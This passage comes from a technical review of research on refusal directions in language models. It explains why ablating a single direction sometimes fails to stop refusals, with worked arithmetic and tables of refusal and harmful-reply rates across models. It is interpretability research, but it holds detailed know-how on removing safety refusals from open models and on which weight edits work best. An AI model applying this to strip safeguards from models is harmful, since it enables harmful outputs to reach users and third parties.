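Even with a perfect estimate of the refusal direction $r$, ablation can fail to stop refusals if the activations are offset from zero along $r$. Suppose harmless prompts average $-4$ along $r$, harmful prompts average 1, and the model refuses whenever the component is above $-2$. Ablation sets the component to 0 for every prompt, so the model still refuses the harmful prompts and starts refusing the harmless ones too.

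Young's data mostly count against this explanation. An offset like the one in the example should make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Young ran 350 harmless prompts, and the share refused fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models in the main set. The exception was the difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B, which didn't work.

Marshall and colleagues found evidence of a different failure, in which ablation is too strong. They tested an intervention based on the affine account on ten open models and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than simply adding a vector. Their evidence against plain ablation comes from one model, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which wrote nonsense after ablation but stayed coherent under the affine intervention. From its activations, they concluded that plain ablation was too strong for this model, though not for Llama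 2. That would happen if the harmless average were far from zero on the other side, so that ablation overshoots it. Such a model would show almost no remaining refusals in a naive count, so the error would make ablation look more successful.

The affine account also does not explain why Marshall and colleagues got the best control by pushing somewhat past the two averages. They suggest that the estimated vectors may be flawed, or that ablation may not erase all the information about refusal. In preliminary tests, a more sophisticated method of linear erasure did not help and often made the results worse.

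Refusal can also survive because $d$ points partly along the average harmless activation. This can happen even though the subtraction cancels whatever the two averages share, for instance if harmful prompts produce longer activations in roughly the same direction. Removing $r$ then takes away part of what the model needs for ordinary requests. Young's search limited how far an edit could shift the model's predictions on such requests, so this damage could lead the search to select a weaker edit. In the main pairs, 24 searches were for edits that remove directions, and in 15 of them the limit ruled out an edit that would have left fewer refusals on the development prompts.

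### Outlier channels and the failed Gemma-4-31B edit

In some models, a few channels (single components of the residual stream) have values far larger than the rest. A small relative difference between harmful and harmless prompts in one of these can outweigh everything else in the average. Suppose that the refusal signal is a difference of 1 in each of 100 channels, which gives it a length of 10, and that one outlier channel unrelated to refusal happens to differ by 30. The cosine between the mean difference and the refusal signal is then

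$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2}} \approx 0.32,$$

and by the formula at the start of this section, ablation leaves 90 per cent of the signal.

Young cites blog posts by Lai (2025) and Mishra (2026) that attribute failures of difference-in-means on Gemma-3 to outlier channels. Leung tried a one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, but it refused only about 40 per cent of harmful prompts before any ablation. Leung had set a minimum of 50 per cent in advance and so drew no conclusion about the model.

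The difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B looks like a similar failure. In Young's search, refusals on the development prompts fell below 98 per cent only when an edit shifted the model's predictions on harmless requests by more than thirty times the permitted limit. A vector dominated by outliers could cause this, since removing it might disrupt ordinary behaviour long before it reduced refusals.

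But Young argues that outliers alone do not explain the failure. Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B both have outliers among their normalisation gains (the learned factors that rescale each channel), yet the same kind of edit lowered refusal somewhat on Gemma-2-27B. Young did not test what caused the difference.

Another of Young's edits in the same study also assumes a single direction, but it estimates that direction and changes the weights somewhat differently. It lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate from 89.3 to 40.4 per cent. A single-direction edit could therefore remove more than half of the model's refusals, although the difference-in-means version did not.

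### Where in a layer to take the average

The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, including any information about topic and style. Instead of averaging the stream, an experimenter can average one layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared the two methods in Mistral-7B and in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries information between positions without attention.

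The experiments added a refusal direction rather than ablating one. Both models faced a jailbreak that, without the addition, produced harmful replies to 98 per cent of requests, and the addition was meant to lower that share. Within each model, every added vector had the same absolute size.

| Where they estimated the direction | Where they added it | Harmful replies, Falcon-Mamba-7B (%) | Harmful replies, Mistral-7B (%) |
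|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6 | 15 |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6 | 23 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100 | 48 |

Estimating the direction at a different place made a large difference, but adding it at a different place made no clear difference, since the gap between 15 and 23 per cent is within sampling error for 100 prompts.

The figure of 100 per cent is misleading. Bosco and Srinivasan found that strong pushes along the residual-stream estimate make Falcon-Mamba produce repetitive text, which the judge counts as harmful. At a lower strength, the same kind of estimate reduced harmful replies in Llama-3.1-8B from 27.5 to 7.5 per cent while every reply stayed coherent. The best fully coherent result with the layer-output estimate was 20 per cent. The residual-stream estimate therefore contains a usable refusal signal but works over a narrower range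 of strengths than the layer-output estimate.

This makes the result hard to apply to ablation, which removes the whole component and so has no strength to choose. Removing an estimate that includes a lot besides refusal would do more damage and take out less of the refusal signal, so the comparison gives a reason to suspect residual-stream estimates. The comparison doesn't show whether ablating a layer-output estimate would leave fewer refusals.

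### The leak in post-norm models

A perfect estimate doesn't help if the edit leaves part of the direction behind. In many transformers, the last weight matrix of each attention or MLP block writes straight to the residual stream, so removing $r$ from the matrix removes it from everything the block writes. Post-norm models add a step in between. They divide the block's output $o$ by its root-mean-square size and then multiply each channel $i$ by a learned gain $\gamma_i$. The component along $r$ that reaches the stream is

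$$\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\, r_i\, o_i}{\mathrm{rms}(o)}.$$

The weight edit ensures that $\sum_i r_i o_i = 0$, but this guarantees a result of zero only if the gains are all equal.

In a two-channel example, let $r = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and let the edited matrix produce the output $(1, -1)$, which is orthogonal to $r$. The output's root-mean-square size is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Gains of 2 and 1 then turn the output into $(2, -1)$, whose component along $r$ is $(2 - 1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, almost a third of the vector's length. The equivalence that Arditi and colleagues drew between editing the weights and subtracting from the activations therefore does not hold in these models.

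A leak doesn't necessarily preserve refusal. If the block wrote $(1, -1)$ for every prompt, the leak would be a constant 0.71 and would give later layers no information about harm. The leak can carry a refusal signal only if it differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and we can't tell from the algebra whether it does.

Young ran a control for the leak on all four post-norm models in the main pairs, using the variant edit rather than the difference-in-means one. The control lowered refusal by 4.2 points on Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 on OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 on Olmo-3.1-32B. The newer model changed more in both families, so the leak can distort comparisons between releases. With the control, the newer Gemma refused about 20 points less than the older one, compared with a gap of under 5 points without it.

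Under the variant edit, the newer OLMo's refusal rate was 61.4 points higher than the older one's without the control and 57.0 points higher with it. The part of the leak that the control removed can therefore account for only a small part of that gap. Young confirmed the correction in the weights but did not measure how much of the direction was left in the residual stream when the models ran.

The Gemma-4-31B result is harder to interpret because the model's average score on five capability benchmarks fell by 21.4 points under the control, compared with 8.1 points for OLMo-2-32B. Some of Gemma's lost refusal may therefore reflect general damage. Since Young did not apply the control to the difference-in-means edit, the 34.8-point OLMo gap under that edit may still include some leakage.

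### Whether a better single direction ends the refusals

If a faulty estimate or edit is to blame, fully removing some single direction should end the remaining refusals, whereas no single direction will be enough if the model needs several removed. Finding one that works would settle the question for that model, provided that the model still works normally. Failing to find one would be less informative, because the right direction might not have been tried.

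A model's own mean difference is often not the best vector to remove. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find directions that, according to Young, outperform it. Bosco and Srinivasan found a better one for Llama-3.1-8B by fitting a linear map from Falcon-Mamba's activations to Llama's and using it to transfer Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 2.5 to 79.0 per cent, while removing Llama's own direction raised it only to 50.5 per cent. Removing a random direction sent through the same map raised it to 8.0 per cent. In Falcon-Mamba, removing a direction transferred from Llama did slightly worse than removing the native one (36.5 against 41.5 per cent).

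Young's variant edit comes closest to this test on models that still refuse many prompts after the difference-in-means edit. Qwen2.5-32B refused 47.4 per cent of prompts after the difference-in-means edit and 3.9 per cent after Young's, while Qwen3.8-27B refused 74.3 and 14.0 per cent. Most of the surviving refusals in these two models therefore came from a poor vector or a poor edit, and ending them did not require removing several directions from the same layer. But Young's search could choose a different direction for each layer, so the result doesn't show that one vector was enough for the whole network.

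Olmo-3.1-32B showed the opposite result. It still refused 65.0 per cent of prompts after the variant edit, barely less than the 68.3 per cent after difference-in-means, and about 57 per cent with the control for the leak. Either none of these edits found the right direction, or the refusals have another source.

The evidence on Gemma-2 conflicts. Young notes that the small effect of difference-in-means on Gemma-2-27B agrees with *Skin-deep* by Dongyub Jude Lee and colleagues (2026) and *COSMIC* by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in which single-direction edits also did little on Gemma-2. But Young also cites *Measuring alignment-induced activation shifts correctly* by Nakamura (2026), which reports a case where removing a single direction was enough on Gemma-2-9B.

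If Nakamura's result holds, removing one direction is enough in at least one Gemma-2 model, so a faulty estimate or edit becomes a more plausible cause of the failures in other Gemma-2 models. The result doesn't prove this, because the experiments used different set-ups and a 27-billion-parameter model may represent refusal differently from a 9-billion-parameter one. Applying the same procedure to both sizes, and checking how much of the direction remains in the residual stream afterwards, would help show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

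## Refusal spread over several directions

If a model's refusals depend on more than one direction, ablating a single direction can leave some refusals in place even when that direction was estimated accurately and removed correctly. However, a model can use several directions in three different ways, and in one of them, ablating a single direction should leave no refusals.

Suppose each request produces a signal along two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses when the signals add up to more than some threshold. A harmful request gives a signal of 3 along each direction, a total of 6. With a threshold of 4, ablating either direction lowers the total to 3 and the model answers. The directions are interchangeable in this case, because ablating either one stops every refusal.

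With a threshold of 2, the remaining 3 is still enough for a refusal. Either direction can now cause a refusal without the other, so residual refusal stays at 100 per cent until the experimenter removes both. Signal strength would vary between real requests, so removing one direction would stop some refusals and removing another would stop more.

The directions can also be specialised. Requests for dangerous information might activate one direction, and requests for something the model can't do might activate the other. Ablating one direction would then end all refusals of one kind and none of the other, so the residual refusal rate would depend on the mix of test prompts.

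Adding a large enough amount along either direction produces refusals in all three arrangements, so only removal experiments can tell them apart.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to search for directions that pass both of their tests for a refusal direction, monotonic scaling (for addition) and surgical ablation (for removal), in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating one optimised direction was about as effective as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 40 per cent smaller on average.

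They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone of $N$ dimensions is the set

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\},$$

without the zero vector, where $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length one and every direction in the set has both properties.

The example with two signals shows why the weights can't be negative. The harmful request has the activation $(3, 3)$. Ablating $b_1$ leaves $(0, 3)$, and ablating the direction halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$ leaves $(0, 0)$. But ablating $b_1 - b_2$ changes nothing, because that direction is perpendicular to the activation.

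Ablating a single direction, such as the halfway direction, can remove two signals at once, but only if the signals rise in a fixed proportion. If a request had signals of 5 and 1, ablating the halfway direction would leave 2 and −2, and a model that refuses whenever either signal exceeds 1 would still refuse the request.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the cones by sampling 256 directions from each one, ablating them one at a time and measuring how often the model gave harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. In the Qwen 2.5 models, however, more of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions.

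Cones remained more effective in the larger Qwen 2.5 models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more perpendicular directions that control refusal. The residual stream has 5,120 components in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. This doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B kept more refusals than Qwen2.5-7B in Young's comparison, because every direction in a cone is supposed to stop refusals on its own, and a larger cone therefore provides more single directions that work.

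A cone can also exist in a model with only one refusal signal. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction $u$, halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$. Both $b_1$ and $b_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $u$, so ablating either one removes half of the signal, and ablating any direction between them removes more. If half the signal is too weak to cause a refusal, every direction in the cone passes the removal test. In five dimensions, with $u$ equally close to all five basis vectors, the cosine is 0.45, and ablating $b_1$ leaves 80 per cent of the signal. A single direction could then account for the cone only if the model stopped refusing after losing a fifth of its signal. In both cases the directions at the edge of the cone have the weakest effect, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that the edges tended to fail first.

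One of their experiments suggests that the directions in a cone are not fully interchangeable. For each harmful prompt, they tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. For comparison, they ablated a single direction and sampled the same number of replies. With few attempts, using several directions produced more harmful answers than using one, so some directions seem to work on prompts where others fail. With many attempts, random variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

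### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Ablating a direction $v$ leaves the component along a perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged at the layer where the ablation is applied, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation. For example, if a later layer adds 4 units along $r$ whenever the component along $v$ exceeds 1, ablating $v$ prevents that addition and so also reduces the final component along $r$.

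Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B with a second refusal direction perpendicular to it. At every layer, they measured how closely the activations for 128 harmful prompts aligned with each direction. Ablating either direction reduced their alignment with the other in later layers. Two perpendicular refusal directions may therefore be two places to interrupt the same process.

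They proposed representational independence as a stricter condition. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and let $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ be the activation when the experimenter ablates $v$ throughout the network. Then $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\big).$$

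In practice the equalities hold only approximately, and the search enforced them at the last token of the prompt.

In each model, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. Ablating any of them produced more harmful answers than ablating a random vector. But the effect shrank with each new direction, either because the search became harder or because a model has only a few directions of this kind.

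In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a cumulative effect. The share of harmful answers rose with each additional direction and passed the result for the single difference-in-means direction once four were gone. Further directions added little. (Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such gain.)

This is the best evidence that refusals in one model can survive the removal of one direction because other directions back it up. If the directions had been fully interchangeable, removing the first would have stopped the refusals, and removing the others would have had no further effect. But only with four independent directions did ablation outperform removing one difference-in-means direction, so a single ablation could also affect most of what the four controlled.

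The cumulative effect does not prove that there are four separate mechanisms. Splitting a single refusal direction into four equal perpendicular parts and removing them one by one would also reduce the signal by a quarter each time. The four directions can't be parts of the difference-in-means direction, because they are independent of it, but they could be parts of a better refusal direction that the averages only partly captured. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

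### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Joad and colleagues looked for specialised refusal directions. They collected 11 kinds of prompt from four public data sets and estimated one difference-in-means direction for each kind in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven kinds concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. The other four are incomplete requests, requests with no definite answer, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as a person.

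In Gemma, a typical pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for crimes were almost the same (0.92), while the direction from XSTest was nearly perpendicular to the one for incomplete requests (−0.06). A clustering algorithm separated the seven safety and policy directions from the other four.

These differences are too large to come from the choice of prompts within a kind. When Joad and colleagues re-estimated a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the average cosine was between 0.96 and 0.99. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either, since every kind covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11.

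To separate subject from type of refusal more directly, they rewrote prompts to keep the subject but call for a different kind of refusal. They estimated new directions from the rewritten prompts and added them to Gemma's activations on 50 harmful prompts. Adding the direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26. Directions from two of the other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect. Directions from prompts rewritten to call for safety refusals raised the number of those refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance.

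Even when refusal directions differ, ablating one may affect the refusals associated with the others. Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction and tested each model on 47 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Gemma-2-9B, still refused (%) | Llama-3-8B, still refused (%) | Qwen-7B, still refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
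| No determinate answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Safety (WildGuardMix) | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Four content-policy kinds (SorryBench) | 0–6 | 2–11 | 0–11 |
| XSTest | 4 | 30 | 6 |

Joad and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the non-safety kinds, which fits Gemma, but some of the figures for Llama and Qwen are much lower. Gemma's figures are also easier to interpret because the unedited model refused all of these prompts, so its percentages are retention rates. Llama and Qwen got the same prompts whether or not they had refused them before the ablation.

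Gemma's results partly fit the idea that different directions control different kinds of refusal. Ablating the safety direction left a far larger share of its non-safety refusals than of its safety refusals, but still stopped more than half of the non-safety ones. The split is less clear in Llama, which after ablation still refused 43 per cent of the CoCoNot safety prompts and only 11 per cent of the incomplete ones.

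### Conflicting results for the safety direction

A second experiment in the same paper gives very different figures. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts of all 11 kinds that the models normally refuse. In the main results, ablating the direction from the WildGuardMix safety prompts stopped only 12.5 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 14.1 per cent in Llama and 1.8 per cent in Gemma. Ablating a direction labelled as coming from an even mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87.1, 69.5 and 81.1 per cent, respectively.

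The paper's appendix shows that the mixture is mislabelled, so these figures don't support the idea that each kind of refusal has its own direction and that only a mixture captures what they share. Qwen's 87.1 per cent comes from a direction estimated from WildGuardMix safety prompts alone. The figures for Llama and Gemma do come from mixtures, but from the best of five samples under a different selection rule. The even mixture averaged 35.0 per cent in Qwen, 37.9 in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma.

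The appendix also gives separate results for the two groups of refusals. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of safety and content-policy refusals that the ablation stopped, and the second is the percentage of non-safety refusals it stopped.

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety prompts, as one of the 11 kinds | 7.6 / 23.0 | 8.4 / 24.4 | 2.5 / 0.0 |
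| Another set of WildGuardMix safety prompts | 92.4 / 75.7 | 64.5 / 53.3 | 95.7 / 25.0 |
| Even mixture of all 11 kinds, average of five samples | 36.7 / 31.4 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 57.4 / 16.2 |

The second row agrees with the findings of Arditi and colleagues, who tested harmful requests. In Gemma, removing this direction stopped 95.7 per cent of safety and policy refusals but only a quarter of other refusals. In Qwen, removing the equivalent direction also stopped three quarters of non-safety refusals, so the models differ in how specialised their directions are.

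Even the first row is consistent with the 2024 result. A category's average can identify the category clearly and still lower refusal very little when ablated. Arditi and colleagues tested many candidate directions and kept the one whose removal lowered refusal the most, so they would have discarded a direction as weak as the one in the first row before their final test.

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. In Gemma, two directions from the same data set stopped 2.5 and 95.7 per cent of the same refusals. Yet directions from different WildGuardMix samples had an average cosine of 0.98, and at that similarity ablating one removes about 96 per cent of a signal along the other. Either the rules for choosing prompts made the two directions much less alike than this, or something else differed between the experiments. The paper doesn't identify the safety direction behind the 47-prompt results,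 but it can't be the weak one in the first row, because it stopped nearly all of Gemma's policy refusals.

The figures for the XSTest direction also conflict. Ablating it stopped 73.5 per cent of Qwen's refusals according to the main results, but 91.8 per cent according to the appendix. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether Llama refused all of its test prompts before the ablation.

The low figures for the individual directions are weak evidence that each kind of refusal needs its own ablation, because sampling alone could change the outcome considerably. In Qwen, five even mixtures stopped between 16.8 and 63.8 per cent of refusals.

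If the directions were strictly specialised, each should at least stop refusals of its own kind. In Gemma, the four non-safety directions stopped between 0 and 4.7 per cent of non-safety refusals, which include refusals of their own kind. In Llama, they stopped a larger share of non-safety refusals (27 to 50 per cent) than of policy refusals (6 to 8 per cent). But the hate-speech direction did too (36.7 and 9.6 per cent), so Llama's non-safety refusals may be easier to stop, or Llama may never have refused some of the non-safety prompts.

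### Why adding a direction can work when removing it does not

Adding a direction had much more uniform effects than ablating one. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the activations on 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 that did not. When the addition was strong enough, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both groups, whichever direction they used. They compare this to a single control knob, because every direction pushed the model towards refusing everything. But Qwen refused only about half of each group when they added the direction for incomplete requests.

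The directions differ more in their effects at moderate steering strength. At one such setting, Gemma refused 38 to 40 per cent of the benign prompts when steered with the four non-safety directions and 56 to 82 per cent with the seven others. Joad and colleagues note in an appendix that the curves approach near-identical results at high strength.

Some arithmetic shows how adding and ablating can disagree about the same direction. Suppose that later layers compute a refusal score $w \cdot x$ and that the model refuses when the score is positive. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of the direction $r$ changes the score to

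$$w\cdot x + \alpha\,(w\cdot r),$$

while ablating $r$ changes it to

$$w\cdot x - (r\cdot x)(w\cdot r).$$

The experimenter can choose $\alpha$, but the prompt fixes $r \cdot x$. Suppose $w \cdot r = 0.4$. Adding 20 units of $r$ raises a harmless request's score by 8, from −4 to 4, so the model refuses it. If a harmful request has a score of 5 and a component of 3 along $r$, ablation lowers its score by only 1.2, to 3.8, so the model still refuses it.

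Adding a large enough multiple of any direction that partly overlaps with $w$ can therefore produce refusals. Ablating that direction stops refusals only if it also carries enough of the score on harmful prompts. The single knob is good evidence that the 11 directions feed into the same decision, but it doesn't show that refusals depend on any one of them.

The directions do change the reason the model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities to Gemma, all of the refusals they classified cited the model's own limits, even though the requests were harmful. With the WildGuardMix direction, every refusal cited safety or ethics. Llama's refusals followed the direction less closely. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar effect. On a matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge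 direction produced more refusals that cited a lack of knowledge, and adding the safety direction produced more that cited safety.

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain the common effect. These are networks trained to break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each kind of prompt in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) most associated with refusal. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. They conclude that the different directions combine a shared core of refusal features with a smaller number of features that affect style or subject. The overlap may overstate the size of the core. If fewer than 1,000 features were active on these prompts, inactive ones could have filled the remaining places on every list.

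### Evidence for one dominant direction

A model can have many refusal-related directions and still depend mainly on one, if the others act through it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this in Llama 3.1 8B in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They gave the model extra safety training on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) and compared its activations before and after. They fitted a linear map to the changes and split it into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each explained.

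The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and when Pan and colleagues removed it, the model lost its ability to refuse. Several smaller directions corresponded to how a request was framed, such as a hypothetical story or role-play. When one of these was removed, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others.

When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions but not the dominant one, the signal along the dominant direction shifted and the model refused less. This means many directions could affect refusal in a model even if every refusal depends on one of them. Ablating that direction would stop all refusals, while ablating a framing direction would leave most in place.

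This evidence is limited because the method detects only what changed during one additional round of training. Pan and colleagues point out that it can miss features the model already had. A dominant direction that appears after brief training on jailbreaks may not exist in a model whose developer built up refusal over several training stages.

Pan and colleagues also found a sign that refusal is spread over several directions. The refusal direction estimated in the usual way had a cosine near zero with each of the directions from the map, yet both it and the dominant direction predicted refusals well in later layers. They suggest that the usual estimate combines several safety features.

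In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They defined steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control, both when adding directions and when ablating them. Control should improve up to that number and then level off. They tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the reply was coherent.

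One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and more dimensions added little. Wang and colleagues also report that different methods of extracting the direction worked about equally well (all three in Qwen and two of the three in Llama). The two that worked in Llama, an average and a singular-vector method, give nearly the same direction when all pairs of prompts differ in much the same way. The result is therefore stronger evidence that one direction is enough than that a model has several interchangeable ones.

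The results were different when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request. They estimated separate directions for these refusals by contrasting them with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Removing five dimensions still didn't control the refusals. In Llama the ablation had little effect, and in Qwen it made the replies incoherent. Removing the direction for safety refusals did little to stop them either.

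A model that refuses because it is instructed to partly resembles Llama-2, which stayed mostly safe after a weight edit as long as it had its default system prompt. However, that prompt sets out safety guidelines and doesn't instruct the model to refuse everything. In the test by Wang and colleagues closest to Llama-2's case, the prompt instructed the model to decline harmful queries, and ablating one direction still stopped the refusals.

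Refusal might also not follow straight directions at all. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models: A Nonlinear Perspective* (2025) proposes this based on methods that compress activations into a few dimensions for plotting. Such plots can show that harmful and harmless prompts form curved or complicated clusters, but they are weak evidence about how refusal works because they don't show that those shapes affect whether the model refuses. Showing that would take an intervention that follows the proposed curve and stops refusals that remain after linear ablation.

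For refusals of harmful requests, these studies support one dominant or easily replaced direction more than a set of directions that an experimenter must remove in full. Gemma 2 2B is the main exception. But the models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, while the highest residual refusal rates in Young's comparison came from models with 27 to 32 billion. The experiments did not include Olmo-3.1-32B, which still refused about two thirds of harmful prompts after two different edits, so its refusals could still depend on several directions that can substitute for one another.

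## Directions that change between layers, and layers that compensate

Directional ablation removes one fixed vector from a network with dozens of layers. It could fail because the refusal direction changes from layer to layer, so a vector estimated at one layer fits only the layers nearby. It could also fail because later layers rebuild the refusal after the edit, which researchers call self-repair. The phrase "refusal is distributed across layers" often covers both, but the direction changes between layers even in the unedited model, whereas self-repair happens in response to the edit.

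### A direction that turns

Suppose refusal lies along $r = (1, 0)$ at one layer and along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ at a later one, so that the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. Ablating $r$ from $u$ leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which is 80 per cent of the original length. In general, ablation leaves a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

of the length when the cosine is $c$. Even at a cosine of 0.9, 44 per cent of the length is left.

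How much of the signal a later layer receives after the ablation depends on the direction it reads along. A layer that reads along $u$ receives 0.64 of the signal, the $1-c^2$ from the earlier calculation. A layer that reads along $(0, 1)$ receives 0.8 both before and after the ablation, so it loses nothing.

A change in the refusal direction between layers isn't enough to preserve a refusal when the earlier direction $r$ is removed. If the later layers compute the signal along $u$ from the earlier signal along $r$, removing $r$ also prevents the signal along $u$ from forming. The model keeps refusing only if information about harm also reaches the later layers without passing through $r$, for example if attention carries it directly from the words of the request. A low cosine between the directions at different layers therefore shows only that the change in direction could explain the remaining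 refusals.

The mean difference can also change direction because it captures different features at different layers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into components and looked up the features most related to them. For one component, the top features at an early layer concerned step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at a late layer concerned apologies and safety warnings. Ablating this component at the late layer left 75 per cent of replies to harmful prompts as plain refusals and turned another 15 per cent into softer deflections. A late-layer vector may therefore capture how the model phrases a refusal more than what made it refuse.

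### The Llama-3.2 replication

*Refusal Structure Across Models* and *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct* describe an informal replication on seven small chat models, which provides the best evidence that the refusal direction changes between layers. The author estimated a vector at each layer from harmful prompts and near-identical harmless ones, then ablated one layer's vector throughout the network while the model answered 100 harmful prompts. A language-model judge scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance. The table shows the average score, as a percentage, for each model's most effective vector.

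| Model | Peak compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15 |

The author takes the score of 21 per cent to mean that the model still refused nearly 80 per cent of prompts. But the judge could give half marks, so the share of prompts with no compliance at all could be anywhere from 58 to 79 per cent.

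In Qwen-1.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors from later layers point in nearly the same direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, only neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and the author concludes that refusal there occupies a subspace of several dimensions. (The write-up isn't entirely consistent. It later says that similarity across layers "remains high" when the vectors come from more extreme prompts.)

Removing the vectors of several layers together raised compliance in Llama-3.2-1B from 21 to about 36 per cent, and including vectors from more layers added little. This should have ended most of the refusals if the only problem were that the refusal direction changes between layers. Most of the resistance therefore has some other source, or none of the vectors was a good estimate of the refusal direction.

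The vectors may be poorly estimated. They all came from the last token of the prompt, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched over several positions. How well a vector separated harmful from harmless prompts was also a poor predictor of its effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the most effective vector separated the two sets less well than vectors from later layers that were half as effective.

Other studies don't find these models unusually resistant. Hadetskyi and colleagues placed both small Llama-3.2 models in their most susceptible tier, though only for cybersecurity refusals. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), an intervention on individual neurons lowered refusal from 90 to 34 per cent in both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.2-1B can evidently lose most of its refusals, so the 21 per cent may be due more to the vectors than to the model.

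The author also noticed that the edited Llama-3.2-1B sometimes answered requests about theft but usually still refused those about murder or explosives. This suggested two tiers of refusal, with a deeper one that linear ablation doesn't reach. Vectors estimated from extreme prompts alone raised peak compliance to just 26.5 per cent, an increase that may be noise. A single signal could produce the same pattern if extreme requests start further above the refusal threshold, because removing the same amount from every request would leave more of the extreme ones above it.

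#### Similarity between layers and effect on refusal

In Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective vector came from a layer before the large block of similar later layers. It scored 79.5 per cent, while vectors from nearby layers scored between 10 and 57 per cent. The author suggests that earlier layers determine whether the model refuses and later layers pass that result along, so similarity between layers reflects "stability, not decision power".

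The experiment does not support the first half of this reading, that the later layers have little influence. The author applied each vector across the whole network, so the differences in scores come from the vectors, not from where they were applied. The scores show that vectors from the later layers are worse estimates of whatever controls refusal. To test the influence of the layers themselves, the author would have had to ablate the same vector at different depths.

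### One vector or one per layer

Another informal study, posted to a forum in 2026, tested more directly whether the refusal direction changes between layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Its author estimated a mean difference at every layer from 297 harmful prompts that the model had refused and 297 harmless ones, then compared three ablations on 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

| What the author removed | Success by phrase search (%) | Refusal score |
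|---|---|---|
| The vector of the most effective layer, at every layer | 97 | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own vector | 97 | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own vector, with the most effective layer left alone | 98 | −0.96 |

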